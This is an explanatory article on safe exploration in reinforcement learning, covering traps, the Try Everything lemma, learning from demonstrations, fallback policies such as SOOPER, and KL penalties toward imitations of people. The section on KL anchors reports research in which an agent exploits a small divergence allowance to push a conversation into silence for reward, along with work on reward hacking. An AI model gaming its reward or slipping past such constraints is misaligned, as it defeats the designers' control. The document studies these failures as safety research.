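# Using human knowledge to let learning agents explore more than they could justify alone

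## Why an agent cannot explore safely on its own knowledge

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a learning system try unfamiliar actions without causing irreparable damage. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation.

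The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for only γ^t of its value. An agent that knew all the probabilities could calculate a good policy, but in practice it has to learn them by acting.

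An agent explores when it takes actions whose results it cannot yet predict well, in order to learn from them. If it only exploits, always taking the action that looks best so far, it may settle into a mediocre habit and never discover anything better, so every learning method includes some exploration. The simplest method usually takes the best action known so far, but takes a random action with some small probability ε. It does not check whether the random action could do damage. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most exploration methods ignored risk in this way. This is harmless for a program learning a board game, but a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and a medical system cannot try out dangerous treatments to see what they do.

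People still manage to learn dangerous skills. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The novice spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, sets it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the power is cut. The novice can do this only by knowing before the first flight that low flight is safe and high flight is dangerous, which an agent with no prior knowledge would have to learn by crashing.

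### Traps, and the habit of assuming there are none

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy, often the best possible one. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent has in effect learned the task. Theorists have proved that many algorithms have sublinear regret.

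Most of those proofs depend on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, say that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. It lets an algorithm try every possible behaviour, because later steps can make up for any early mistake. A catastrophe, such as a self-driving car crash, is an outcome that later steps cannot make up for.

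The assumption takes several forms, and some are easy to miss. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions and nothing carries over between rounds, a lower bound on the reward is enough. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that this bound limits how much the agent can lose from any single action, which makes reckless trials tolerable. In an MDP, theorists either let the environment reset after each episode or assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe ergodicity as a world where any mistake can eventually be forgiven, and they complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality even though most physical systems would break long before the agent finished exploring.

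A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent can never return to good outcomes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it more exactly as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. An irreversible change is a trap only if the part of the world that the agent can no longer leave offers less than the part it left behind. Mixing cream into coffee, an example from the thesis *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), is irreversible but harmless.

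A move can be unsafe even when a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which the agent can move to a state that certainly has a route home, but two routes are equally likely to be the real one. The move is unsafe because the agent would not know which route to take.

Kosoy concludes that algorithms built to have sublinear regret over broad classes of trap-free or resetting environments will fall into every trap they encounter in a world that has them. This happens because the algorithms never quite stop exploring at random, which is also how they achieve their regret guarantee in the safer environments.

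### Heaven or Hell

A cleverer algorithm could not do without the assumption, as a small problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows. An agent has two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. It cannot ignore an untried action, because that action might lead to Heaven, but trying it risks Hell.

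Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and consider two possible worlds. In one, the left-hand action leads to Heaven; in the other, the right-hand action does. If the agent goes left with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These losses add up to T for any p, so in at least one world the agent expects to lose at least half the available reward. The first step reveals which world the agent is in, but by then it is too late to use the information. Kosoy makes the same argument with a pair of mirror-image MDPs in which the safe action and the trapdoor have swapped names, and concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them.

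Giving the agent a safe option to do nothing does not solve the problem. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that sees an input at each step and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining is harmless, but the agent never learns what reward committing would have earned. They suppose that the agent acts for T steps and every input is at distance T from the familiar ones, then compare two worlds. In the first, committing always earns 1. In the second, it earns 1 − LT, where L is the rate at which rewards fall off with distance. An agent that never commits loses T in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

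Liaw and Plaut also give a cautious algorithm that has no mentor and achieves sublinear regret when the inputs come from one fixed distribution. But in their setting, abstaining is safe, committing is rewarded on the most familiar input, and similar inputs bring similar rewards. The agent did not discover these facts through its own trials, and someone had to be able to vouch for them.

### An agent that must try everything

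Heaven or Hell concerns one choice, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result about an agent's whole lifetime. The proof starts from a requirement modest enough to sound safe.

The requirement is strong asymptotic optimality. An agent meets it if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between the value of what it is going to do and the value of the best it could do from its current situation shrinks to zero over time, with probability 1. "Value" means discounted future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal, because the best policy would do equally badly from there.

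The theorem adds one assumption, which the paper calls No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. The environment may give maximum reward infinitely often, but never in an unbroken run that fills most of the agent's planning horizon.

Cohen and colleagues derive the Try Everything Lemma from these two premises. Suppose the agent keeps meeting a certain situation, and in that situation it has pulled a certain lever nine times and will never pull it again. Suppose also that a second environment matches the real one until the tenth pull, after which it pays maximal reward forever. The agent never observes a difference between the two, so it acts the same way in both. The second environment is computable, so the agent must approach optimal behaviour there too. The best move there is to pull the lever whenever the situation recurs, and its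 value is 1. Because the agent does not pull, it gets the same value as in the real environment, which stays short of 1 by No Heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts the requirement that the agent approach optimal behaviour. So the agent must pull a tenth time, and by the same argument an eleventh, and so on forever. The lemma covers plans of any finite length as well as single actions.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps arriving in some recognisable situation where a particular plan of fixed length would bring the event about with probability above some ε. The agent tries everything infinitely often, so it carries out that plan infinitely often. After n separate attempts, the chance that the event has still not happened is at most (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 37% after a thousand attempts and less than one in twenty thousand after ten thousand.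 This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it reaches a condition in which it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world could not lose every such opportunity without also losing much of its ordinary capability. Requiring optimality only on average over time, a weaker condition, yields nearly the same theorem. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out, but he never did, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

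The theorem applies to agents that must become optimal in every computable environment, including contrived ones where pulling a lever for the tenth time brings an enormous reward. It doesn't show that every learning agent eventually destroys itself. It also gives no time by which destruction must occur, so an agent with a finite working life might be retired long before then.

The theorem does not cover all agents. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable environments by prior probability and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example. One action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability ½ to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the uncertain action at the start, because trying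 it once is worth 0.5875 and leaving it alone is worth 0.5. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes has risen to 102/103, and another trial is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then stops exploring, which seems sensible given the theorem.

But the agent's caution now comes from its prior, which can be wrong. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, cite an earlier result that a Bayesian agent does not explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior, and that a bad enough prior can keep it following almost any policy that earns some reward. Exploring enough to correct its beliefs would lead the agent into the traps, but if it explores less, it is stuck with the beliefs it was given. This leaves the question of where good initial beliefs might come from.

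### Two buttons and a hint

Suppose an agent faces two buttons that look alike. One starts a machine that produces reward forever, and the other destroys the agent. The designers have set a risk limit, the largest probability of harm they allow, of 1%. The agent has no information to tell the buttons apart, so pressing either one carries a 50% chance of destruction, fifty times the limit. The agent is therefore not allowed to press either button, and it gets no reward.

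Now a technician who is right 99% of the time points to one of the buttons. Pressing it carries a 1% risk, which is exactly the limit, so the agent may press it. Only the technician's information made this experiment permissible, since the buttons are the same and the agent has had no new experience of its own.

But suppose the technician is right only 90% of the time, while everyone still believes it's 99%. The agent's calculation doesn't change, so it presses the button, even though the real risk is 10%, ten times the limit.

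Experience will not expose the error in time. If the agent survives, that outcome had a probability of 99% under the believed figure and 90% under the true one, so a single success barely favours either. Let the agent meet a fresh pair of buttons every day, with a fresh hint. At 99% accuracy, its chance of having survived drops below one half on the 69th press. At 90% it does so on the seventh. (This also shows that a limit on each action is a different thing from a limit on the whole career. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe constraints of the second kind, which cap the probability that the agent ever fails.)

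Serious methods have the same structure as the toy example. In Moldovan and Abbeel's approach, the user picks a safety level, and the algorithm considers only policies that keep the probability of being able to return home above that level. It calculates this probability from the agent's prior belief about how the world works. If that belief is wrong, the algorithm can meet its constraint while the real helicopter crashes much more often than the user agreed to.

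*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent choosing between two levers, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30% of the time. In 99% of the simulated worlds, the better lever also carries some chance of a loss of 1,000. A Bayesian agent whose prior correctly put the share of these risky worlds at 99% had a catastrophe rate of 4%. The same algorithm with a prior that put the share at 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. This is a toy experiment, and the second prior was about as wrong as possible, so the size of the increase should not be generalized to other settings.

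Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent that does not estimate how likely the world is to be risky and instead picks the action with the best worst case. Its catastrophe rate matched the well-informed Bayesian agent's at 4%, but it still relied on outside knowledge, because it had a built-in description of the safe and risky worlds, including which lever would hold the trap. Its caution also led to higher regret when risky worlds were rare. When only 1% of the worlds were risky, it had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior, which had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

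### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues group the literature into three approaches to avoiding the Heaven or Hell problem: assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent knowledge in advance, and letting it ask for outside help while it learns.

It is reasonable to assume recoverability where it exists, and engineers can sometimes create it. In a simulator every crash ends with a reset, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, recommends doing as much exploration there as possible. But simulators lack some of the intricacies of the physical world. In Kosoy's examples of a spacecraft, a surgical operation and a rescue, the agent first encounters those intricacies during the real task, when mistakes matter.

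The other two approaches rely on human prior knowledge, meaning information about what is safe that people supply before or during learning, rather than information the agent gains from its own trials. Kosoy argues that this requirement is easier to meet than it seems, because the knowledge already exists for any task a person can do. The remaining problem is transferring it to the agent, either by writing a formal specification or by keeping a person involved while the agent learns. Kosoy prefers the second because much of what people know is intuitive and hard to write down.

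Human knowledge can take several forms. A person can demonstrate the task so that the agent starts from behaviour known to work. Designers can provide a fallback policy, a cautious policy believed safe, which takes over when the agent's own choice looks too risky. They can also specify a safe set, which contains the states, actions or settings currently treated as safe to try. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from such a set and extends it to neighbouring states when the evidence indicates that they are safe too. Designers can also write a formal rule and enforce it with a shield, a component that uses a model of the environment to block or replace actions.

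People can also intervene while the agent is learning. An overseer can veto a proposed action before it takes effect, and engineers can train a classifier, called a blocker, to imitate those vetoes and later take over from the overseer. Or the agent can ask a mentor, which may be a person or a policy, what to do in the current state. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, and the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues explore this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that methods that need a person available are hard to use when the agent takes too many exploratory actions for people to check, or takes them too fast for people to judge.

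Like the technician's hint, all of these can be wrong in two ways. A false permission is an unsafe action that the human knowledge, or a model built from it, treats as safe. A false prohibition is a safe action that the knowledge or model treats as unsafe. If the technician judges each button separately, calling the fatal button safe is a false permission, and acting on it once may be fatal. Calling the good button fatal is a false prohibition, and the agent misses a payout it could have had.

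False prohibitions are much harder to find than false permissions, though they are usually the lesser evil where lives are at stake. An agent tends to discover a false permission by acting on it, although by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. A false prohibition keeps the agent from taking the action that would refute it, so ordinary learning produces no evidence against it. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that a shield may make an agent too conservative because the agent never experiences parts of its world. Designers who move a threshold to reduce one kind of error will generally get more of the other. If they require hints to be right 99.9% of the time, the agent can no longer act on hints from the honest technician who is right 99% of the time, and it goes back to pressing neither button.

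## Demonstrations and cautious fallback policies

The most direct way to tell an agent what is safe is to show it. A recorded demonstration consists of states that a person reached and got out of again, so an agent that stays near them does not have to find out by trial whether they are traps. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration such a record can replace. They were building an autonomous helicopter and could not use the algorithms with the best theoretical guarantees. The leading one, E3, keeps steering towards states whose behaviour it cannot yet predict until it has an accurate model of everything within reach, which for a helicopter includes crashing. Abbeel and Ng already knew the danger of aggressive exploration from their first crash, when a human pilot testing the limits of flight moved the control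 sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

### Learning how the machine responds

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, a teacher first performs the task many times while a computer records every state and action. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from these records, then computes the policy that would earn the most reward if the estimates were right. It tries this policy on the real system and stops if the average reward is close enough to the teacher's. Otherwise, it adds the records of the failed trials to its data, re-estimates the probabilities and tries again. It never chooses an action in order to learn from it.

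The algorithm learns from the demonstrations how the helicopter responds to the controls, and works out for itself how to fly. The teacher therefore doesn't have to be an expert. The proof holds even for poor demonstrations, provided they pass through the states that a good policy would use.

Explicit exploration becomes unnecessary because of the Simulation Lemma. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are within ε of the truth for some set of states and actions, and a policy leaves that set with probability at most η during a trial of H steps. Then the model's predicted reward for the policy differs from the real reward by at most H²εR + ηHR, where R is the largest reward available in one step. A model can therefore be badly wrong about most of the world and still predict a policy's reward well, as long as the policy rarely leaves the states and actions it models accurately.

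After enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's reward accurately. The algorithm chooses its own policy over the teacher's only if the model predicts that it will do at least as well. If that policy then does clearly worse in reality, the model's prediction was wrong, and by the lemma the policy must have had a real chance of visiting poorly modelled states. Those visits supply the missing data, so this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters. The agent therefore still explores, but only when an error in the model makes unfamiliar states look good.

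Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the algorithm stops after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that its final policy earns at most a chosen tolerance α less than the teacher's. The guarantee does not cover the trials along the way. Whether a failed trial ends in a heavy landing or destroys the helicopter, it adds data and the next trial starts afresh, which again assumes that the system can be reset. Experience suggests the trials will be mild. Of the many dozens of reward-seeking policies that the two researchers had flown, none had deliberately jerked the helicopter about as their pilot had. This is encouraging for helicopters with a good initial model, but the evidence comes from one project.

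The theorem also assumes that the reward function is known, and that the system either has finitely many states or follows equations that are linear in known features. In the finite case, a sufficient number of demonstrations is 4096|S|³|A|H⁵R³/α³ times a logarithmic factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a toy problem with ten states, two actions, trials of ten steps (H), a reward of at most 1 per step (R), a tolerance of 1 (α) and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 17 trillion demonstrations. The constants in such proofs are very loose, so the formula doesn't predict how many demonstrations a real helicopter needs. But the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to a helicopter flown on a realistic number of them.

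*Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) similarly objects that the guarantee holds only when the number of demonstrations is of order 1/ε³ for an acceptable error ε, and that the algorithm then needs about 1/ε⁵ interactions of its own. The paper instead gives the agent a bonus for exploring, so it doesn't need abundant demonstrations. Demonstrations can replace exploration in the situations they cover, but the agent still has to explore the rest.

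### How small copying errors add up

Many systems skip the model and copy the teacher's actions, using ordinary supervised learning to predict what the teacher would do in each state. Abbeel and Ng remarked that this had worked in various applications but generally lacked strong guarantees. Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) showed why it can fail even when the copy seems nearly perfect.

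The training examples all come from states the expert visited. A mistake takes the learner slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go on and is more likely to make another mistake. A car trained on recordings of good driving may have no example of steering back from the verge, because the driver never drifted there.

Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Under Ross and Bagnell's bound, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The T is squared because the learner has made its first mistake by step t with probability at most tε, and after that mistake it at worst incurs a penalty of 1 at every remaining step. Summing tε over all T steps gives roughly T²ε/2, which is within the bound.

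With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, T²ε equals 100, which is the most that any policy could lose, so the bound is uninformative. Calculating the worst case directly gives a smaller loss. If each step independently carries a 1% chance of a first mistake, and that mistake ruins the rest of the run, the learner makes a mistake in 63% of runs and loses about 37 steps on average. If it could correct every mistake immediately, it would lose about one step on average. The error rate is the same in both cases, so testing the copy on the expert's recordings would not distinguish them.

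In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on the old and new examples together. After several rounds it has examples of how to recover from its own typical mistakes. The bound on its extra cost becomes uTε plus a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2, then for a 1% error rate over 100 steps the new bound is about 2, while the old bound was 100.

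This depends on u being small, which amounts to assuming that mistakes are recoverable. If one wrong action leads into a trap, even an expert cannot limit the damage, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. DAgger also collects corrections by letting a partly trained learner enter states the expert would have avoided. A person who can take over during the run reduces that danger, but basic DAgger corrects drift without protecting against catastrophe.

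### A fallback held in reserve

A copied policy that has to perform the whole task has many chances to drift. Designers can instead let the agent act freely as long as a fallback policy could still take over safely. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, turn this idea into an algorithm called SOOPER, with proofs and a test on a real car.

SOOPER works in a constrained MDP, which has a cost as well as a reward at each step. The expected discounted cost of an episode must not exceed a budget d set by the designers. If a crash has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and d is 0.05, then, ignoring discounting, the agent may crash in one episode out of twenty on average. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter guarantees, under which the agent avoids particular states with high probability, to future work.

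The fallback policy can come from recorded data or from a simulator whose error the designers can bound. It must meet two conditions. First, when started from the usual initial states, it must stay within the budget in every version of the world the designers consider possible. Second, from any state, its expected future cost in the real world must be no higher than that of the best policy that stays within the budget. The second condition is hard to meet because the learner may switch to the fallback in states that the fallback would never have reached by itself.

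The agent also learns a model of the dynamics, with an estimate σ of the model's uncertainty at each state and action. The theory requires the true dynamics to lie within the model's error bands with high probability, as they do under the Gaussian-process confidence bounds common in this field. To judge a proposed action, SOOPER uses the model to simulate taking it and then following the fallback for the rest of the episode. It sums the predicted costs and adds a penalty proportional to σ at every step. Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty this total, Q, is at least as high as the cost under the worst model within the error bands, so the algorithm does not need to search for that model.

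At step t the agent may take its proposed action only if

cost so far + γ^t Q < d.

Otherwise the fallback takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

Suppose the cost budget is 10, with no discounting, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. The model predicts that its next action will add 1 and the fallback policy a further 2, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 9, so the agent takes the action. Its incurred cost is now 5, and it proposes an action in a less familiar situation, with the same predicted costs but a penalty of 3. The total would be 11, so the fallback takes over. In a later episode, after more data have cut the penalty to 1, the same action brings the total to 9 and the agent may try it. The set of permitted behaviours expands in this way without anyone having to redefine it.

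The safety proof follows the same steps. Before every action, the agent checks that it could hand over to the fallback afterwards and still expect to finish within the budget. This check covers a handover at the next step. No earlier check covers the first step, so the proof uses the assumption that the fallback, if followed from the start, can be expected to finish within the budget.

The agent takes most of its risks in simulation. It plans inside its learned model, where an imagined episode ends as soon as the switching rule would call the fallback. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. It learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely do better, and it explores because it gets a bonus for visiting states where σ is high. Data from real episodes then improve the model.

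Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret over N episodes, measured against the best policy that respects the budget. The regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from about N log N observations. This bound is sublinear when Γ grows very slowly, but if Γ grew as fast as the seventh root of N, the bound would be linear and would not guarantee any learning. The bound counts every episode, whereas earlier methods that explored for safety before pursuing reward had guarantees only for the final policy.

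The constant in this bound can be enormous. The proof requires the fallback to be somewhat random, so that it occasionally takes the actions the best policy would take. As a result, the constant includes a factor of exp(D²/2σₐ²), where D is the width of the action range and σₐ is the spread of the fallback's choices. For actions between −1 and 1, this factor is about 3,000 when the spread is 0.5 and about 10^87 when it is 0.1. The safety theorem does not depend on this factor, but the regret theorem may be uninformative for any training run of practical length.

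### What happened on the simulated tasks and the car

In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the idealised model with an ensemble of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They report that this was reliable in practice, but the theorem does not prove that it is, so the experiments also test the substitution.

The researchers trained SOOPER's fallbacks under altered physics, then continued learning under the true physics, on five simulated tasks that included walking, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car. In the race-car task, the first simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and on each it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within the limit. It did the same on a version of the pole task in which the agent saw only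 small greyscale images.

In another test, the fallback policy came entirely from 2 million recorded transitions in a task where a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and outperformed the other methods.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind three tyres, with control signals sent 60 times a second and delays in steering and measurement. Starting from a fallback trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit throughout, averaged over five repetitions. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently without exceeding the limit. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved performance while staying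 within the limit.

In the appendix, the researchers tested changes to SOOPER. When they stopped ending imagined episodes at the handover, the agent had no reason to avoid behaviour that would trigger the fallback, and its costs remained high on the two tasks they examined. A larger uncertainty penalty kept the agent within the cost limit more consistently, while a smaller one let it earn more reward. Three fallbacks with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal performance. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, although the fallbacks had been trained without them.

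These ablations all used fallbacks that were cautious enough, so the consequences of using an unsafe one have to be worked out from the proof.

### If the fallback is unsafe

Suppose the budget is 10 but the fallback actually costs 12 from the starting state. If the learned model is accurate, the agent's first proposed action will usually fail the check, because taking it and then following the fallback would exceed the budget. The rule then switches to the fallback, and the episode costs 12. The agent exceeds its budget by following its safety procedure, and this can happen in every episode.

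If some first action does pass the check, the rest of the safety proof still holds without assuming that the fallback is good, because an accurate model has already counted the fallback's real cost. But without that assumption, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent always has an affordable action. It guarantees much less if the model is also wrong. If the model estimates the fallback's cost at 6 when it is really 12, the rule will let the agent spend money it needs for the handover and won't correct the mistake before the money is gone.

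A fallback can also stay within the budget but use more of it than the best policy would from some states. Wendl and colleagues say that SOOPER then converges to the best policy it can safely reach with that fallback, which may not be the best one overall. More data will not remove this false prohibition, because the limit now comes from the fallback, not from the agent's ignorance.

SAILR (2021), a related method included in the SOOPER experiments, compares the risk of a proposed action with that of the backup policy's choice and intervenes when the difference is too large. Like SOOPER, it treats a handover to the backup as the end of a training episode. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee requires handovers to become rare over time, without conditions that ensure they do. They also ran SAILR with a hand-written backup that only braked, on a navigation task whose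 goal they had shrunk to half its radius. The robot stayed safe but learned more slowly than with SOOPER, whose fallback had learned to reach the larger goal and so, unlike braking, carried information about where to go.

Recovery RL (2021), by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, learns a fallback policy instead of requiring a finished one. It first uses recorded examples of violations to estimate how likely an action is to lead to one, then trains a separate recovery policy that takes over when the estimate is too high. Because people supply examples of danger rather than a policy known to be safe, the protection is limited by what the agent learns from those examples.

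RLBUS, published by Rabiee and Safari in 2025, uses several backup policies and a known model of the dynamics. A state counts as safe if at least one backup can keep the system safe from there, and the method trains an additional backup to enlarge the set of safe states. A poor backup does little harm because the method can use the model to detect that it fails. The guarantee of no violations during training therefore depends on the model, and the published demonstration was on an inverted pendulum, a much simpler system than a race car.

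### Staying close to an imitation of people

A policy learned from people can also serve as an anchor. The agent pursues reward but is penalized for behaving differently from that policy. In 2024, this was the usual way to fine-tune leading language models with reinforcement learning, with a base model trained to predict human text as the anchor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the anchor can fail in unfamiliar situations, even if the people it imitates would never misbehave.

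The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio of the agent's probability of an action to the imitation's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the actions the agent takes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent always does something to which the imitation gives a probability of one in a million, the divergence is about 13.8 nats. If the imitation gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, which is why the measure looks attractive for safety.

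But an agent can be close to an imitation of people without being close to the people themselves, because an imitation rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose people never press a certain button, and an imitation that has learned from them gives pressing it a probability of 0.5%. The imitation is still an excellent copy by the measure used in training. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

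The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations and any simple event that has never happened, there is a twin hypothesis in which people behave the same way until the event occurs and pursue the agent's reward from then on. (Cohen and Hutter's Try Everything Lemma, in the previous section, also relied on two worlds that match until a certain moment.) The twin's program is only slightly longer, and both hypotheses fit all data from before the event equally well, so the imitator must give the twin some weight. If the additional program is 20 bits long, the twin has about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight, and the agent can switch to near-maximal reward-seeking after the event for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats.

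More demonstrations barely help, because the limit on divergence that would keep the agent from near-maximal reward depends on the amount of data only through the complexity of the simplest future event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They separately assume that near-maximal reward would be disastrous, and support this with earlier work on imperfect reward functions.

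No real system is an ideal imitator, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Mixtral, a language model, played a student in a conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by another program. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments) to either 10 or 20 nats.

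With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its allowance at the beginning to establish the silence. Continuing it used very little, because Mixtral itself predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent established the silence less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89%.

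Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that the teacher keeps silent in this way in even that small a share of real training conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior differed more from the people's than from the imitation's. The effect was no weaker in the longer conversations they tried, and at 20 nats the added length made empty replies more frequent. An allowance that looks small per token can therefore permit a large and lasting change.

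The experiment supports part of the argument by showing an agent using a small allowance to push an imitation into simple behaviour that people would not show. But it involved no unprecedented event or catastrophe. The theorem also relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence was simple for other reasons. Both Mixtral and the model that judged the transcripts are far weaker than current models. The theorem concerns much more capable agents, so the experiment cannot settle whether they would exploit the same weakness in more dangerous ways.

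Later work shows that the anchor is useful, but that its value depends on the reward and the reference policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the researchers trained the reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty, which suggests the penalty had mainly been making up for errors in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how hard it is to set the penalty when the reference policy is mediocre, because a strong penalty holds the agent near that policy's level and a weak one lets it exploit a faulty reward.

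*GARDO* (2025) gives a formula that shows the same weakness in diffusion models, which generate images and similar data. Under the best KL-regularised policy, the relative probability of two outputs is the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their measured reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy gives both outputs the same probability, only the exp(Δ/β) term matters. With Δ at 1 and β at 0.1, the higher-scoring output is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even if it is worse. An imitator that knows little about a new situation has little basis for giving the options different probabilities.

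*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that penalises the agent for differing from a baseline policy in how often it visits each combination of state and action, rather than only in its choice of action. This addresses the drift that Ross and Bagnell analysed, since the method penalises a small change in behaviour that leads to very different states. The method still needs a trustworthy baseline policy.

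Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. Suppose three plausible models put the probability of pressing the button at 2%, 0.1% and zero. A Bayesian imitator that weights them equally gives 0.7%, and an agent that is certain to press the button has a KL divergence of only about 5 nats from it. The pessimistic imitator gives zero, so the agent cannot press the button under any finite limit on the divergence. If the true description of the person is among the plausible models, a limit measured from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

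Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but where a catastrophe is possible they are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble includes every plausible model of the person. The caution also blocks some useful actions, because the agent cannot take an action unaided if even one plausible model rules it out.

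## Expert-specified safe sets and how they grow

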